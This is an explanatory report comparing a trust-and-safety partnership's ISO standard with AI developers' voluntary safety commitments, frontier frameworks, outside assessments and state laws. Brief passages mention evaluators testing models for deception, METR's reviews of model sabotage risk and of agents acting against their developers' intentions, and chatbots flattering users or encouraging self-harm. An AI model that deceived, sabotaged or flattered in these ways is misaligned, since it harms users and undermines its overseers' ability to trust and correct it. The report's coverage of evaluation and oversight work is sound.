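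The standard will make laws more consistent only if governments choose to use it. World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade give international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC note, but those rules cover goods and put little pressure on governments regulating social media. A regulator could not simply make the text compulsory, because so much of it is optional. The regulator could require large platforms to carry out a Level 3 assessment and file the results, but it would have to write that requirement itself.

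### Who has taken it up

The British Standards Institution, the UK's national standards body, has formally adopted ISO/IEC 25389. It offers a British edition and recommends it to organisations operating in or with the UK. Adoption makes the standard easier to find and cite in Britain, but it isn't a decision by Ofcom and doesn't oblige any British company to use the standard.

Other support amounts to endorsement. CyberPeace's *From Principles to Practice* welcomes the standard as a significant milestone but wrongly describes it as created under the direction of JTC 1. The partnership wrote the text and JTC 1 adopted it, so the description credits the framework with independent drafting it didn't have. The webinar's organisers encouraged hosting companies, registries and registrars to compare their processes with the five commitments and to try a light self-assessment, but the published readout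 names no company that had done so.

The partnership told Ofcom that some members had used the Safe Framework in legal risk assessments before it became a standard, so there is some evidence of company use. But there is no public example of a company or regulator using it because it became a standard. By late 2026, no company was publicly known to have released its results under ISO/IEC 25389, and no regulator was known to have written it into a binding rule. Eighteen months is a short time for a standard, and one meant for internal use could spread through the industry with little public evidence. The lack of public evidence also makes it hard for the partnership to prove that this is happening.

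The standard's text can still change, and at the webinar the partnership invited comments for a coming review, particularly from infrastructure companies. JTC 1 is responsible for maintaining the standard but may leave the work to the submitter's own group if JTC 1's representatives can take part. A national body that wants the standard to cover public reporting could raise it there, but it would have to persuade the companies whose results would become public.

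## AI developers' voluntary commitments since 2023, compared with the partnership

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House's request. Google, Meta and Microsoft had also helped found the partnership, which had hoped to pilot outside assessments that year. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, accepted the commitments in September 2023, and Apple did so in July 2024.

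The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, to share what they learned about risks, to guard their model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated sound and pictures, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as early cancer detection. The promises applied only to models more powerful than existing ones, so they didn't cover products already in use.

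The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero may mean that a company didn't disclose its work, since most of the commitments didn't require it to publish proof.

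One indicator is directly relevant to the partnership, because the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. To earn the point, a company had to publicly name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection earned it. Meta and Microsoft did not, although both were founders of the partnership.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum began in the same month as the first White House commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined its four founders in May 2024. The founding statement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, lists safety research, best practices and the sharing of information about "trust and safety risks" among the Forum's aims. Members must develop and deploy frontier models and demonstrate a "strong commitment" to their safety, but the statement gives no test for that commitment. Under the statement,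 the Forum would have an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds, while the founding companies would arrange the funding and lead the work through an executive board.

The Forum's six members were also the six highest scorers in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Most of this gap probably reflects what kind of company joins the Forum, since all six were already among the richest or best-known AI developers when they signed in the first round. Companies also earned one of the 30 points largely by belonging to the Forum, but that point explains only about three of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

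The Frontier Model Forum mainly publishes guidance. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists seven publications between October 2023 and June 2025, on topics such as how to set risk thresholds and when to test a model. None of them assesses a member, so the partnership's anonymous 2022 report gave the public more information about how its members were doing.

### Seoul and the safety frameworks

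At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, again including Google, Meta and Microsoft, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the original signatories, and four more companies signed later.

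Under a frontier AI safety framework, a company generally names a dangerous ability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards against misuse or theft, and if no safeguard is good enough, it must stop. The Seoul text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, commits signatories in the extreme case "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", which is stricter than anything in the partnership's commitments.

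Each company sets its own thresholds, though, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders help check that it follows its framework, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. The other eight had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, but anyone could see which companies had missed it.

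Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33% and Cohere came last with 8%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and Microsoft 18%, which was also the median. The standard is deliberately demanding for such a young field, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%. (The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework, which came third.)

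These scores measure what companies wrote down, which can differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without the report on test results it had promised in its framework. A careless company with a detailed document would outscore a careful one with a thin document. The researchers concluded that only independent audits would let outsiders tell the two apart.

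### Promises that changed

Companies at Seoul reserved the right to change their approach, provided that they explained the changes publicly. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 individual commitments through twelve revisions of the frameworks to test how well companies explained their changes. For 64% of the material changes, the company's own account of the revision omitted what had changed, the direction of the change, or both. For 30%, the account didn't identify the change at all. Three quarters of the changes Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment, and companies were less likely to announce a weakening clearly than a strengthening.

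An AI model did the first round of coding and the repeat checks. Zhu then reviewed about a third of the results, but no second person coded them independently, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Zhu also found an easy remedy already in use. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy with every revision of its framework since version 2.2.

Some companies have also retreated from their strictest promise, which was to pause on their own when a model approached a danger line. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, had seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies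 retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. One reason to do this is that a developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. But Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures its risks against the others', standards can fall across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them.

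Because the frameworks were public, outsiders could at least see the retreat. If a member of the partnership stopped using one of the 35 practices, it would have no public document to revise, and probably nobody outside the company would notice.

### Outside assessment of AI developers

AI developers began letting outsiders examine their models before there was an agreed method for assessing the companies themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that the company has supported independent tests of unreleased models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups assessed whether the model might deceive people, how well it could plan laboratory work and how useful it was for cyberattacks.

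The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes its members' approaches to outside assessment. An outside assessor can confirm the developer's own results, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. An assessor who only supplies expertise is closer to extra staff than to a check on the company. The Forum doesn't prescribe any of these approaches. It says that outside assessments complement internal processes but don't replace them, and that results are hard to compare because technical standards don't yet exist.

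These assessments mostly concern models, and a company can pass them while ignoring parts of its own framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer check whether the company follows its framework. Such a review would not assess whether the framework is good enough. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning a compliance review.

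How much the public would learn from a compliance review depends on its design. In the lightest version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the fullest version, reviewers also interview staff and inspect technical systems, and the company publishes a summary every year and delays some releases until it complies in key areas. Finding a suitable reviewer is also difficult, because the big accounting firms know how to review compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as the non-profit METR have the opposite strengths. Reviewers can also be a security risk. The paper describes an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

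METR has since shown what outside assessors can publish. It reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models in October 2025 and March 2026. It later reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates research. For that review, METR drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR published the original and updated versions of the review, with an appendix on the differences.

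METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot that came closest to an industry-wide exercise. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions. Google and Meta thus took part in a published outside assessment of their AI work while the partnership had still published no outside assessment of their trust and safety work. The pilot covered one kind of risk over one month, so it was much narrower than a review of a whole framework.

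Outside evaluators gained more access to AI developers in the autumn of 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

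The comparison with banks makes the arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, since a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers and a bank cannot end the visit, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even so, an assessor who can publish findings about a named company over its objections has a power that the partnership has never publicly given anyone. As recently as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance with safety frameworks were limited and that no standardised external audits existed.

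### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Developers that materially change their framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu argues that this is the wrong requirement, because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing the commitments it has changed. A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law is unclear about what counts as a violation.

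New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law requires large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers. The public record of a violation may deter companies more than the fine.

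Illinois went further with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028 and will give AI developers a duty similar to the one the Digital Services Act placed on the largest platforms. Auditors will have similar difficulty deciding what counts as good enough. If they measure a company against its own framework, the company will have a reason to keep the framework vague.

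### Lessons from trust and safety

On the Lawfare podcast *AI Safety Meet Trust & Safety with Ravi Iyer and David Sullivan* (Frazier, Sullivan and Iyer, 2025), the partnership's director, David Sullivan, recommended its five commitments and ISO/IEC 25389 as a source of ideas for AI products. He called this "a tiny bit of self-promotion". He thinks the constant talk about models is a distraction, because people encounter AI through products. He advised AI companies to get three groups talking to one another: the staff who work on catastrophic risks, those who work on bias and accountability, and trust and safety teams.

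Ravi Iyer, a University of Southern California researcher who once worked on moderation at Meta, partly disagreed. He argued that some faults, such as a chatbot's habit of flattering its users, are better fixed in the model, since later adjustments can leave the underlying ability in place and other people can undo them. He also warned against judging safety by how much content breaks a company's rules, and would rather ask users what has happened to them. His team at Meta could lower that measure because it had defined the problem, but users kept reporting harms that the definitions missed.

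Others have drawn on the trust and safety field more broadly. Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) gathered lessons from more than forty experts for future online spaces. In *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, Ash (2026) urges people building AI forums to use existing institutions, but he doesn't mention the partnership. Few writers besides Sullivan seem to have offered the partnership itself as a precedent for AI developers, so the comparison below is original and based on the record on each side.

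| | The partnership | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| What a company promises | Five general commitments about process | Eight White House commitments and, at Seoul, a public framework with limits on severe risk |
| Who sets the thresholds | Nobody sets a limit on harm, and each company writes its own content rules | Each company, with government input "as appropriate" |
| Results by company | No, only combined results from 2022 | Yes, with separate frameworks and test results for named models |
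| Who checks | The company's own staff, with no published outside assessment | The company's own staff and invited assessors, while researchers score the public documents |
| What happens on a breach | No set penalty | No set penalty under the voluntary commitments, but fines under state laws |
| Outsiders in governance | They can comment but can't be full members | The Forum planned an advisory board, with company leadership of the executive board |

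The partnership has a common method but very little public evidence from its use. AI developers have published far more, but their documents use different terms and thresholds. A common method could help them, and one option in the paper by Homewood and colleagues is much like the partnership's. A reviewer would break a developer's framework into processes and rate how mature each one is. This would make companies easier to compare, but it would share the weakness of the 2022 ratings, because a company can have a mature process for testing a model and still release a dangerous one.

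### Where the comparison weakens

Trust and safety teams deal with harms that happen every day. An assessor can sample last month's appeals, and users and journalists will often notice if a platform fails badly, even without an assessment. The worst harms that AI developers worry about are rare or have never happened, so an assessor has few or no cases to sample, and a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Outsiders therefore depend more on what the developer lets them see, which makes a purely internal assessment even less convincing for frontier AI than it was for content moderation.

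This difference doesn't apply to everything AI companies do. Trust and safety teams are familiar with harms like a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself, and the company can count complaints, survey users and review how staff responded. The partnership's practices fit that work much better than they fit testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons.

The number and variety of companies matter too. The partnership kept its commitments loose partly because an online shop and a chat service have little in common. The Forum's members are few and build similar models, so they could accept stricter common criteria more easily. Publishing only an average would also conceal less about each member, because readers could often guess which of six companies had done badly. The White House commitments show the problem with ignoring such differences. Wang and colleagues found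 that some companies had promised to protect model weights although they largely didn't develop models, while others earned points for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures that their models couldn't produce.

Finally, people have run appeals processes for decades and broadly know what a good one looks like, but tests for dangerous AI abilities are new, and experts still disagree about what a given result means. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with international risk standards and found that the frameworks often fail to explain why thresholds are set where they are. The standards are more systematic, but abstract and too slow to change for frontier AI. An early standard could therefore lock in a poor test for years. Sullivan worries similarly about laws that turn into checklists.

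Unsettled science is a weaker reason to delay checking whether companies keep their commitments. If a developer promises to test a model before release, a reviewer can establish whether it ran the test and whether anyone acted on the result, even while experts disagree about how good the test is. The promise does have to be specific enough for the reviewer to tell whether the developer kept it.
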